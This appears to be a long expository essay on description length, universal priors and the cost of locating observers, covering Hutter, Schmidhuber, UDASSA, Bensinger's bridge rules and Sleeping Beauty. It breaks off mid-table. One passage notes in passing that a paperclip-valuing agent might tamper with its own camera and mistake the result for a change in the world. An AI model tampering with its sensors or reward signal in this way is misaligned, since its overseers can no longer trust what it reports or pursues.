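# Description length as the cost of locating observers and valued objects in a physical world model

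## Description length, universal priors and the problem of saying where you are

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. Computer scientists and philosophers use description length to compare theories of the physical world, on the principle that a theory with a shorter program deserves more belief. Some of them add the length of a second program, which finds a particular observer or object inside the world that the first program generates.

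The description length must also include the bits that locate the observer, because a complete description of a world can leave its inhabitants unable to predict anything. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) gives an extreme case. Writing the binary numerals one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces an endless string that contains every finite string. If a finite string can record our whole universe, the endless string contains that record. The rule for generating it fits on one line, and in a sense it describes everything that will ever happen to you. But Hutter points out that you can't use such a description unless you know where you are in it.

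Philosophers study the same gap as the problem of self-locating belief, which is belief about one's own position in the world rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes the standard cases. In John Perry's, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, but still cannot tell who or where he is. David Lewis's more extreme case has two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each can predict what will fall from both mountains, but he doesn't know which god he is, so he can't predict what he himself will throw.

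"Location" here covers more than coordinates. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He could not have learned from a street address that he was one of the messy shoppers.

### Programs as hypotheses

To measure the description length of a theory, we need a language to write it in. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the usual choice, which is to fix one universal computer as the reference machine. This machine can simulate every other computer, given the right instructions. Its programs are finite strings of bits, and the description length, or Kolmogorov complexity K(x), of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine print x and halt. Choosing a different universal machine changes these lengths by at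 most a constant that does not depend on x, though the constant can be large.

A string of a million zeros has a short description, since a program needs only the instruction "print 0" and the number of repetitions. Grünwald and Vitányi's bound for a string of n zeros is log n + 2 log log n bits plus a fixed overhead (logarithms are to base 2), which for a million zeros is about 29 bits plus the overhead. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no such short description. At most 2^m strings can have descriptions of m bits or fewer, so among strings of any given length, no more than one in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

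In this setting, a hypothesis is a program whose output includes the data seen so far. The rest of its output is its prediction. A lookup table that lists the data is also a hypothesis, but a long one, and a physical law is worth including because it replaces most of the table.

### Why the programs must mark their own ends

Program lengths can be converted into probabilities only if the programs form a prefix-free code, in which no code word is the beginning of another. Without this property, messages can be ambiguous. If every string stands for itself, for example, someone who receives 0000 cannot tell whether the message was 00 followed by 00 or 0 followed by 000. Grünwald and Vitányi give an example of a prefix-free code that uses the words 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the numbers 1 to 4. The string 0111100 can then only mean 1, 4, 2, 1, and the reader knows where each word ends without looking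 ahead. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) makes programs prefix-free by requiring each one to finish with an END command that appears nowhere else in it.

The payoff is an inequality that L. G. Kraft published in 1949. If the words of a prefix-free code have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, then

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

For the four-word code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) proves that the sum cannot exceed 1 by considering an endless run of fair coin tosses. The chance that the run begins with a given code word of length l is 2^−l. Since no word in the code begins another, the run cannot begin with two of them. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their chances add up to at most 1.

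Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some prefix-free code has exactly those lengths. But a particular set of words can satisfy the inequality without being prefix-free, as {0, 00} does with a sum of 3/4.

### The universal prior

Now let the coin tosses feed the reference machine. The chance that the machine reads exactly the program p, and then stops reading, is 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior gives each string x the total chance that the machine prints it:

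$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is the reference machine and the sum runs over every program that outputs x. By Kraft's inequality, the total over all strings is at most 1. The total is usually less than 1 because some sequences of coin tosses start a computation that never halts.

A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program has weight 1/2,048. Each extra bit halves the weight, so twenty extra bits divide it by about a million. If exactly three programs print a string, with lengths of 5, 7 and 7 bits, the string's prior weight is 1/32 + 1/128 + 1/128, or 6/128. The shortest program contributes two thirds of that.

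The shortest program carries much of the sum in general, not just in this example. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Gregory Chaitin equates the shortest program's length with −log P(x), up to a constant. It follows that only a limited number of programs for x can come within, say, ten bits of the shortest, and that the limit is the same for every x. Writers on the subject therefore treat "the shortest program" and "the summed weight of all programs" as interchangeable, although a constant of even a few bits changes the probability by a factor of several.

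To predict the next observation, an observer keeps the programs whose output agrees with everything seen so far and compares the weight of those that continue one way with the weight of those that continue another. If only two programs remain, a 10-bit one that outputs 0 next and a 13-bit one that outputs 1, the odds are 8 to 1 for 0. The sum for a continuing stream of observations counts programs whose output begins with the data, whether or not they ever halt. Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* puts the prior on hypotheses directly and gives a hypothesis H the weight 2^−K(H). The paper's justification is modest. A prior biased towards simple models should fall as complexity rises, and its total must not exceed 1, and this choice meets both requirements.

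Other rates of decline would also do both. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) derives a family of priors in which weight falls exponentially with length, at a rate that depends on the machine's programming language. Solomonoff's prior, in which weight halves with each added bit, is the limiting case at one end of this family. Most of the proposals about observers assume the halving without arguing for it.

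### What it costs to pick one thing out of many

A program needs about log N bits to single out one item from a list of N when no item is easier to describe than the others. Each doubling of N adds one bit. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of the teletype, which needs five bits for each of its 32 characters. Hutter applies the same calculation to observers, using three bits to pick out the Earth among eight planets and 33 bits to pick out one person among seven billion.

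Adding log N bits to a description multiplies its weight by 1/N. Identifying one person out of seven billion by number therefore has the same effect on weight as spreading one unit of belief evenly over all of them.

The 33-bit figure holds only if the program is given the number's length in advance. Otherwise, the number must also encode its own length. The standard prefix-free code in Grünwald and Vitányi takes log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits for a number n, or about 44 bits for the seven-billionth person. Items are also seldom equally easy to describe, so their addresses can differ in length. In the code with words 0, 10, 110 and 111, the first item takes one bit and receives half of the total weight, while the last two take three bits and receive an eighth each. Items with a short distinguishing description, such as "the largest" or "the first", get short addresses.

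### The world program and the locating program

A theory that predicts an observer's data can now be written in two parts. The world program generates the physical world, from its initial state through all that follows. The locating program takes that world as input and extracts the observer's experience from it; its length is the locating cost. Because both programs mark their own ends, a machine can read one after the other without confusion. Their lengths add and their weights multiply:

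$$2^{-(|q|+|s|)} = 2^{-|q|} \times 2^{-|s|}$$

with q for the world program and s for the locating program. Suppose one theory has a world program of 100 bits and a locating program of 40, and a rival has a world program of 110 bits and a locating program of 25. The rival has the more complicated physics, yet its total is five bits shorter and its weight 32 times greater. Hutter proposes to choose between theories by this total.

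Solomonoff's definition requires only that a program print the observations, not that it have two parts. A summary of Rob Bensinger's essays on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes Solomonoff's method as the standard idealisation of "Cartesian" induction, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. In such induction, the reasoner receives a stream of data, and its own computation is not part of the world it models. Writing the program in two parts is a way to include the observer in that world as one structure among others.

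### Bridge rules

Besides an address, the locating program needs a bridge rule that specifies which physical states correspond to which experiences. Once the program has found the right brain or camera, it has a set of particle positions or field values, but the data it must reproduce are colours and sounds, or the bits of a video file.

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) and the essay that preceded it explained the difficulty with a toy agent called Cai. Cai receives a sequence of colours, four at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next ones. It models the world as a three-by-three grid of tiles, each black, white or gray, that change by fixed laws. Cai believes that it is the black tile in the middle and that the four colours come from the four tiles touching it. To test any law about tiles against the colours, Cai must first match colours to tiles.

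Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit all the colours Cai has seen so far. In the first, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. This matching is simple, but the laws for the tiles need several exceptions. The second hypothesis has a single law, that neighbouring gray and white tiles exchange shades, but its matching needs an exception, in which a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The two hypotheses differ on the present state of the grid and on the colours Cai will see next.

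Complexity can move between the physics and the bridge rules, and Bensinger describes both extremes. If the complexity of bridge rules is not counted, the universe might be a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some part of a rich experience. If only the simplest bridge rules are allowed, the world comes out as a collection of objects shaped just like the agent's own mental states. Counting both parts in bits penalizes complexity in either place, but it does not guarantee that the shortest combination is the true one.

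Bensinger argues against writing a fixed bridge rule into an agent, because no designer is certain how perceptions arise from physics and the agent's hardware may change. He wants agents to hold bridge hypotheses, which are bridge rules with probabilities attached, and to revise them like any other belief. A locating program contains a bridge rule and an address, and the locating cost includes both.

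### Observer-moments and the two standard rules

Philosophers had rules for self-location that do not involve programs. Their usual unit is the observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience. The term comes from *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The exact duration of an observer-moment does not matter as long as it is the same for all of them. Bostrom suggests measuring it in subjective time, so that a mind running on a faster computer would have more observer-moments per second.

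Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been randomly selected from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers who count as relevantly like you. A hypothesis does not become more probable merely because it implies that more such observers exist.

Under the self-indication assumption, you treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Other things being equal, a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the weight.

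Self-sampling and self-indication give different probabilities in one of Bostrom's examples. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded person. Everyone knows the set-up and wakes in the dark. Self-sampling gives heads a probability of 1/2, while self-indication gives it 2/3 because heads creates twice as many observers. The lights then come on and you see that your beard is black. You were certain to have a black beard on tails but had only an even chance of one on heads, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3 under self-sampling and to 1/2 under self-indication.

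In Bostrom's own version of self-sampling, you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from its reference class. If an amnesiac, the only observer ever to exist, spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, he should at every moment assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room. This version also lets Bostrom avoid the shift to 1/3 in the coin case. He puts the moments before and after the lights come on into different reference classes, so the person who sees a black beard stays at 1/2. Choosing the reference class remains a matter of judgment.

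Both rules give every member of a class equal weight. A rule based on description length does so only when the members' addresses are equally long, in which case each of N observers gets a weight of 1/N, as in random sampling. When one observer has a shorter address than another, their weights differ, and under the view known as UDASSA that difference is real.

### Pointing at things other than observers

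A program that takes a world as input can return something other than a stream of experience, such as the number of paperclips in the world or the state of one person's health. Anyone who wants an artificial agent to pursue such a thing has to specify it within whatever model of the world the agent has learned, and that specification also has a length in bits.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, predicts with a universal prior and seeks reward that arrives as part of its own input. In the discussion beneath Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse*, a commenter asked whether a similar agent could instead try to maximise the number of paperclips in its world model. Bensinger agreed that it could, and pointed to a variant by Alex Mennen with preferences over its environment, but he doubted that the change would be enough. Such an agent might tamper with its own camera and mistake the result for a change in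 the world, because it has no settled account of how its camera relates to the world. That account would be a bridge rule, so an agent that values outside objects needs one as much as an agent that only predicts.

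## Counting the observer's location as part of a theory's length

Hutter uses the history of astronomy to argue that a theory's length should include the program that locates the observer. A young child thinks it is the centre of the world. Ptolemy's system put the Earth there, Copernicus's put the Sun there, and modern cosmology treats the Sun as one star among billions in one galaxy among billions. With each larger world, astronomers could predict more but could no longer answer a question that the smaller one had settled, such as why you are this person or why we live on this planet.

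Hutter thinks that theories eventually lose predictive power as they posit larger and larger worlds. In Lee Smolin's theory, for example, every black hole produces new universes with different properties. The theory accounts for the existence of a universe like ours because it includes universes of all kinds, but nobody can derive our universe's properties from it without first specifying which universe is ours.

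### A string that contains every history

The string of successive binary numerals, whose decimal version is Champernowne's number, is the extreme case of this enlargement. The program that prints it is far shorter than any program for known physics, so the string would rank above known physics if theories were judged only by the length of the world program.

Its addresses, however, are about as long as the strings they locate. Suppose a binary string u records the whole history of our universe from the big bang onward. Read as a number, u is the u-th numeral in the sequence, so giving its place means writing out u. The string 1101, for instance, is the numeral for thirteen, so it comes thirteenth. It also happens to occur at the start of the sequence, across the joins between 1, 10 and 11, but a long string is unlikely to appear so early. Any given string of n bits begins at only about one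 place in 2^n, so its address will typically still need about n bits.

Your past observations don't help you predict from this string either, because they occur in it infinitely often and are followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. Hutter's *Observer localization in multiverse theories* calls adding the observer's location "necessary and sufficient" to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

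### The rule for choosing a pair

To avoid disputes about human experience, Hutter lets a video camera stand in for the observer. The camera's record is a single string of bits that grows with time. The locating program s has to reproduce this record from the output of the world program q, so it must cover the camera's position, its orientation and what it is able to register. The rule is then:

*Among the pairs (q, s) whose output matches all past observations, choose the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).*

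Running the chosen pair of q and s further gives the forecast. If the world is the string of numerals, q is tiny but s has to contain the whole film u, so the theory that was shortest without the observer becomes the longest once the observer is included.

### Schmidhuber's universes, and all programs at once

In 2000, Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, had already treated the entire history of a universe as the output of a program. He asked how likely you are to be in a particular universe x, given only that you exist. Let h(y) be 1 if universe y contains you and 0 if it doesn't. For any x that contains you, Bayes' rule gives

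$$P(x \mid h=1) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_{z\,:\,h(z)=1} P(z)}$$

The relative odds of two universes that contain you therefore depend only on their prior probabilities. If the prior favours short programs, you should expect to live in the simplest universe that contains you.

Schmidhuber compared several such priors and preferred one he called the speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. It implies that our universe has at most a 2^−n chance of lasting 2^n times as long as it has lasted so far, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute.

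But Schmidhuber gave no program for finding you. The function h indicates only whether you are somewhere in y, so it doesn't distinguish a universe in which you are easy to find from one in which specifying your location takes a trillion bits. If the string of all numerals counts as containing you, it satisfies h and has a very high prior. Hutter describes Schmidhuber's treatment of observers as informal and replaces it with the program s.

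Hutter also builds on Schmidhuber's observation that computing every universe usually takes less information than computing one. A short program can list all programs and run them in turn. To combine the results into one string, Hutter puts each program's output in its own row of a table and reads along the diagonals, which reaches any given position in any row after finitely many steps. If our universe is computable, it is one of the rows.

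Locating an observer in this multiverse requires first specifying the right row, whose label is q itself. The new locating program therefore consists of q, the old s and a fixed routine for reading the table. The multiverse and its locating program are together only a constant number of bits longer than the ordinary theory. Hutter counts this as slightly worse, but a small difference in length can be a large difference in probability. A constant of 50 bits would put the odds against the multiverse at about 10^15 to 1. The constant's size depends on the reference machine.

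Theories with shorter laws often need more bits of specification. The Standard Model of particle physics has about 20 constants that physicists must measure. String theory has almost none, but a string theorist must specify how the extra dimensions curl up. Hutter guesses that the two theories end up about equally long.

### The price of an address

Specifying an observer's location within a single universe takes few bits. Hutter supposes that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed and lists them in the order they formed. Giving the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Specifying the Earth takes another three bits and specifying one person takes 33, for a total of about 111.

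The blog post *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios* makes a similar estimate but includes the time, to the nearest second since the big bang.

| Item | Bits in Hutter | Bits in *A Lower Bound* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moment | not counted | 60 |
| Sun | 75 | 80 |
| Earth | 3 | not counted |
| Person | 33 | 35 |
| Total | 111 | 175 |

Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model and gravity would fill ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He suspects that the shortest program is a tenth as long. Even then, the observer's address would add less than one per cent to the program's length.

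These figures cover only the index numbers. If each of Hutter's three numbers also has to mark its own end, the standard code described by Grünwald and Vitányi adds nearly 30 bits. A program that looks up the Sun in a list of stars must also recognise a star in the raw output of a physics simulation, and later a planet and a person. Hutter notes that one could give coordinates in space and time instead. Coordinates take more bits but need no definition of a star. Either way, the program needs a bridge rule.

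The blog post argues that any sceptical scenario you can think of, however absurd, takes at most 200 more bits to describe than ordinary physics. A program could simulate the universe, find you at the moment you think of the scenario, and print the scenario from your brain. But the program also needs a decoder to read the thought, which the 200 bits don't include and which could add substantially to the total.

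The comparison with 160,000 bits can also understate the importance of the address. We compare two theories by the difference between their total lengths, and 111 bits is a very large difference. A theory that puts us at a random place in a large world has to be at least 111 bits shorter in its other parts to be preferred to a theory that puts us at the centre of a small one.

### The Earth or the Sun at the centre

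Hutter applies the rule to the astronomical tables available in 1600. In the geocentric model, the planets move around the Earth on epicycles, which are circles whose centres travel along larger circles. This model gives positions as seen from the Earth almost directly, so its locating program is short. The heliocentric model has simpler orbits but gives positions relative to the Sun, so its locating program must specify which planet the astronomer is on and convert the coordinates.

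Write G for the geocentric model and H for the heliocentric one. If both fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric pair would win exactly when

$$\text{Length}(q_G) - \text{Length}(q_H) > \text{Length}(s_H) - \text{Length}(s_G).$$

The better theory can therefore have the longer locating program. Hutter doesn't calculate the two description lengths in bits. His preference for the heliocentric model depends on the judgment that Ptolemy's many fitted parameters take longer to describe than a change of coordinates, which is hard to dispute.

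Neither Ptolemy's model nor Copernicus's fit the observations perfectly, so Hutter adds a table of corrections, b, and compares Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s). Observations that neither theory predicts, such as the positions of cars, lengthen both tables equally and so don't affect the comparison. Copernicus's model at first predicted no better than Ptolemy's, so its advantage had to come from simplicity. After Kepler refined it, it also needed a shorter table of corrections.

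### Paying for chance

Some theories give only probabilities. For these, Hutter replaces the table of corrections with a charge for surprise:

$$\text{Length}(Q) + \text{Length}(S) + |\log_2 P(o)|$$

Q and S are now programs that compute probabilities, and P(o) is the probability they jointly assign to the actual observations o. An outcome with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten bits.

Hutter's example is a string that begins 110010010000111111, the binary digits of π. The theory that a fair coin produced the string has a very short program but needs one additional bit to specify each digit. A program that computes π is somewhat longer but needs no additional bits per digit, so it gives the shorter total description once the string is long enough.

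Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, so every current candidate for a theory of everything needs an enormous number of extra bits to specify the actual outcomes. Schmidhuber suspects that a short program generates the apparent randomness, just as one can generate the digits of π. He predicts that the timing of neutron decays follows a hidden pattern. He admits that there is no evidence for one and suggests that nobody has looked systematically.

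The description must still specify the observed outcomes under Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. A program that generates all the branches needs no random bits, but the locating program must pick out the branch in which the observer saw these particular outcomes. For ten events with two equally likely outcomes each, that takes ten bits.

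### Why a shorter theory should be likelier

Hutter offers a proof of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest theory consistent with the observations. He assumes that every computable universe exists. He also assumes that, before you observe anything, you are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some length L, which he then lets grow without limit. He calls this the universal self-sampling assumption.

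The assumption favours simple universes, even though most programs up to length L are nearly L bits long. A short program can be followed by bits that the machine never reads, and each such ending makes a new program with the same output. If the shortest program that fits the data has l bits, it can be padded in about 2^(L−l) ways. A theorem of algorithmic information theory implies that the total number of fitting programs is not much larger. So if the shortest program for one continuation of your data has 100 bits and the shortest for another has 110, about 1,024 times as many programs produce the first.

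Unlike Bostrom's self-sampling, this approach needs no reference class, because it samples from all programs, including those that generate universes without observers. Those who doubt that every computable universe exists have no reason to accept the conclusion, though Hutter points out that they could never refute the premise if our own universe is computable.

The proof also covers only the part of his rule that counts the length of q. To keep the proof simple, Hutter supposes that the observer sees the entire universe, which makes s unnecessary. His reason for counting the length of s is a separate assumption that the observer's program is chosen at random too. Someone who thinks you are equally likely to be any of the people in a given world can accept the proof for q and reject counting the length of s.

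### One pair or all pairs

Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair, while the universal prior adds up the weights of all pairs. Suppose the shortest pair predicts that the next bit is 0, and a thousand other pairs, each ten bits longer, predict 1. Each of these has 1/1,024 of the weight of the shortest, so their combined weight is almost equal to it. The rule predicts 0 outright, but the sum gives 0 a probability of only about a half.

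The gap between the shortest program and the sum stays within a constant when the programs halt. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that the gap has no upper limit for a continuing stream of observations, although the shortest program dominates enough to predict well in the great majority of cases. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, found that predictions from the shortest program alone converge on the truth if the world is computable and deterministic, but generally don't if it is probabilistic.

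Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, therefore uses the sum. Let φ be the whole physical history and a the state of someone's mind. He makes the weight of a roughly proportional to

$$M(\varphi) \cdot m(a \mid \varphi)$$

where M(φ) is the summed weight of the programs that generate the history and m(a | φ) is the summed weight of the programs that extract a from it. He also takes states of the whole brain as the data, where Hutter suggests signals from the sensory nerves. Damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. Under the sum, a mind that many short programs can find has more weight than one that only a single program finds, and UDASSA treats this weight as the measure of an observer-moment.

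### The charge of solipsism

Both versions require a match only with the observer's own data, so it is unclear why the shortest program should contain a world. *Solomonoff's solipsism*, an online discussion post, claims that Solomonoff's method gives zero probability to anything beyond one's own experience, since every hypothesis is just a sequence of states. Commenters replied that the sequence is only what a hypothesis predicts, and that the program that generates it can contain a universe. One expected a general model of the universe "plus a fixed-size 'you are here'" to stay close to the shortest possible length.

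Philosophers had argued over the simplicity of solipsism without counting bits. Bertrand Russell held in 1912 that an external world is the simpler hypothesis. He argued that a cat that exists while nobody is looking would naturally get hungry between meals, but it would be odd for its appetite to grow while it did not exist. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *is solipsism simple*, replied that cats in dreams can get hungry between appearances too, and that a solipsist can say certain sights go with certain feelings of touch simply as a law of experience. He added that the solipsist's small world has far fewer free parameters and unexplained coincidences than the realist's huge one. *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* also names the emphasis on simplicity as one of two major shortcomings in Russell's argument.

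Having fewer entities gives the solipsist no advantage when theories are measured in bits, because a program that generates 10^22 stars need not be longer than one that generates ten. But the solipsist needs laws for how a coin looks as the hand turns it, how cats behave and what telescopes show. If these are written separately, each adds to the theory's length, while the realist needs only the laws of physics and a program that locates the observer. Hutter's 160,000 bits for physics would hold a single uncompressed black-and-white image of 400 by 400 pixels.

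Leuenberger makes the same comparison for brains. He expects a randomly assembled mind-state with human characteristics to need a description on the order of a petabyte, or about 10^16 bits. A mind-state that occurred needs far less, because a program can run the laws of physics and extract it.

Leuenberger assumes deterministic physics here, and chance makes the saving in length smaller. The realist and the solipsist must both encode the random events that affect the observer's data, since truly random bits have no short description under any theory. The realist can leave out random events that leave no trace in the data. The remaining comparison is between the combined length of physics and the locating program and the length of every regularity in a lifetime's experience, described without a world. Nobody has measured either length. For an observer with only a thousand bits of data, a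 plain list would be shorter than the laws of physics. As the data accumulate, the solipsist has to keep adding laws, while the realist's two programs stay the same length.

A solipsist could also let the program compute the whole physical world as an intermediate step and print only the experience. This is the same program the realist uses, so we cannot tell from its length whether the computed world exists. Hutter says only that one might try to treat a non-trivial q in the best pair as evidence for an objective reality. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) starts from experience without assuming a world, and still concludes that you should expect to find yourself in effect embedded in a simple one. It puts the chance of finding yourself in effect embedded in a given world at 2^−K or more, where K is the description length of that world's probability law.

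## Locating cost as the measure of an observer-moment

Hutter adds the locating cost to a theory's length to choose between theories. About a decade earlier, Wei Dai had used a universal prior to assess how likely you are to be one observer-moment rather than another. He proposed the idea in 1998 on the everything-list, a mailing list about the possibility that all possible universes exist. It is called UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is Solomonoff's prior. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by their measure.

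The cryptographer Hal Finney summarized the view briefly in *Summary of UDASSA*. In April 2011 the computer scientist Paul Christiano published the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, apparently without knowing of Dai's version. *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, reconstructs what followed. Dai commented that the idea had been his main approach until he gave it up. Christiano added a note crediting Dai, and nine days after the first post he published a second that presented the idea under the name UDASSA.

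### From simple worlds to cheaply specified experiences

People who use a simplicity prior usually apply it to worlds. They give each world program q the weight 2^−|q| and then need another rule, such as self-sampling, to divide that weight among the observers in the world. Christiano drops the second rule and applies the prior directly to experiences.

Rice suggests imagining a scan of your brain at one moment, encoded in a standard format as a long string of bits o. The measure m(o) of that observer-moment is the string's weight under Solomonoff's universal prior. Hutter's version used the same prior, but the string represented the film from a video camera.

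You are then m(o)/m(o′) times as likely to find yourself in o as in o′. Because the lengths of the world program and the locating program add, an observer-moment has more measure if its world is simple and if it is easy to locate in that world. For two people in the same world, q cancels out. If the shortest programs dominate both measures and one person's moment takes ten fewer bits to locate, that moment has 1,024 times the measure of the other.

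This conclusion does not follow from the premise that simple worlds are likelier, since someone can accept that premise and still hold that everyone within a world counts equally. UDASSA needs the further premise that the prior applies to experiences. Finney defends it by assuming that only information exists. Integers, universes, programs and observer-moments are then all patterns of bits, and observers need no special rule. He regards the universal distribution as the natural weighting of such patterns because it never falls below a fixed fraction of the weight a rival distribution would give. Christiano relies more on what the rule can do. It replaces two rules with one, and he expects it to give answers even in an infinite universe, including an answer to why you are not a Boltzmann brain.

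Finney acknowledges that if you are likely to be a pattern with high measure, as he assumes, you might be a table or the number 3. A very short program prints the number 3, so that number has far greater measure than any person. He replies that we should compare ourselves only with patterns of similar nature and complexity, but that amounts to choosing a reference class, as Bostrom's self-sampling requires. The choice affects how likely you were to be human at all, but not the relative measure of two human observer-moments.

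### Programs that build a world and then select an observer

The universal prior counts every program that prints your observer-moment, including one that contains the whole scan as a list of bits. Finney strongly suspects that such lists contribute very little. He expects most of your measure to come from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe in which observers evolve and one that selects the observer for output. Each part can be short compared with a program that has the observer written into it. Leuenberger's comparison between a randomly assembled mind-state and one extracted from a physical history also suggests this.

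If Finney is right, UDASSA explains why you find yourself in a world with laws. It doesn't need to assume that lawful worlds are more real, because short programs that output a brain do so by computing a lawful world that contains it.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the rule is solipsistic, and Christiano gave the usual reply that the shortest program for a brain generates a world first. He accepted that his starting point is solipsistic, since the prior covers only mental states. But he called this an empty sort of solipsism, because other people's mental states are as easy to describe as yours.

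The same commenter then asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates, or of a cow. A compressed description of Socrates' mind might amount to placing him in a world much smaller than ours and quite unlike it. The commenter found it hard to justify either answer. Finney's claim is persuasive as a comparison with a bare list of bits, but it doesn't rule out a shorter program that builds some other world. Neither he nor Christiano calculated the lengths.

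Another commenter asked whether the prior makes ten heads in a row likelier than an irregular sequence of ten tosses, since the simpler memory should have a shorter program. Christiano conceded that ten heads might be slightly likelier. But a program for the person who saw ten heads must still describe the universe, find the person and specify how the coins fell. Replacing ten random bits with an instruction for "all heads" shortens the program only if the instruction takes fewer than ten bits. After a long enough run of heads it would, but a scientist using ordinary Solomonoff induction would then also begin to doubt that the tosses were random.

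### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

"Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads. Philosophers still disagree. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) offers a new argument against the halfers, in which Beauty dreams before the researchers wake her.

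UDASSA compares the measures of the three awakenings. Suppose the world programs for heads and tails are equally long, and let a, b and c be the locating costs in bits of the heads awakening, the Monday awakening after tails and the Tuesday awakening. Counting only the shortest program for each,

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{2^{-a}}{2^{-a}+2^{-b}+2^{-c}}$$

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the probability of heads is 1/3 if all three awakenings take the same number of bits to locate. If each tails awakening needs one extra bit to specify the day, the probability is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 1/2. If only Tuesday needs the extra bit, it is 2/5. Rice works out the cases of 1/3 and 1/2 and does not know which is correct. The thirder result therefore depends on all three awakenings having equally long descriptions, which the universal prior does not guarantee.

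*Solomonoff induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues for 1/3 without assuming equal lengths. The halfer's extra bit appears because the description gives the coin first and the day second. "Heads" identifies an awakening in one bit, while an awakening after tails also needs its day. But a description can also begin with the day. "Tuesday" identifies an awakening in one bit, because Beauty wakes on Tuesday only after tails. The remaining awakening needs two bits, but it has two descriptions, "tails, Monday" and "Monday, tails". Each has a weight of 1/4, so together they match the 1/2 of a one-bit description, and the three awakenings come out equal. (The post has Beauty wake twice after heads; the labels here follow the usual version.)

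This count leaves out some descriptions. If the coin result and the day can come in either order, "Monday, heads" also identifies the heads awakening, and "tails, Tuesday" also identifies the Tuesday one.

| Awakening | Descriptions and weights | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Heads, Monday | "heads" 1/2; "Monday, heads" 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Tails, Monday | "tails, Monday" 1/4; "Monday, tails" 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Tuesday | "Tuesday" 1/2; "tails, Tuesday" 1/4 | 3/4 |

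The probability of heads is then 3/4 divided by the total weight of 2, or 3/8. (The weights add up to more than 1 because they leave out a bit that a working code would need to show whether the coin or the day comes first. Including that bit would halve every weight without changing the ratios.) So the argument gives 1/3 only if it excludes some valid descriptions. The post states that it has no proof for larger numbers of observers.

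Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" compares two equally simple theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers, and concludes without an experiment that this theory is a trillion times more likely. In *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information, and Solomonoff induction*, a character who uses Solomonoff's method replies that it also takes bits to specify which observer one is. The post still gave the larger theory an advantage of about 28 to 1. Commenters pointed out that this figure came from using observer addresses that did not mark where they ended. With addresses that do, the advantage stays below a fixed limit however many copies of the observer there are.

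*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* accepts that such a reasoner is a halfer and argues that this is a mistake. In its example, Omega, a powerful being, tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the reasoner. The reasoner gives probability 1/2 to not having been copied and 1/4 to being each of the two copies. If Omega made copies, it later shoots one of them, by a rule fixed in advance. The post assumes that the survivor no longer needs a bit to specify which copy it is, so not having been copied and being the surviving copy each get probability 1/2. Omega offers three trades in chocolate bars, and the reasoner expects to profit from each.

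| Trade | Not copied | Copy that dies | Copy that survives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First, before the shooting | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second, before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
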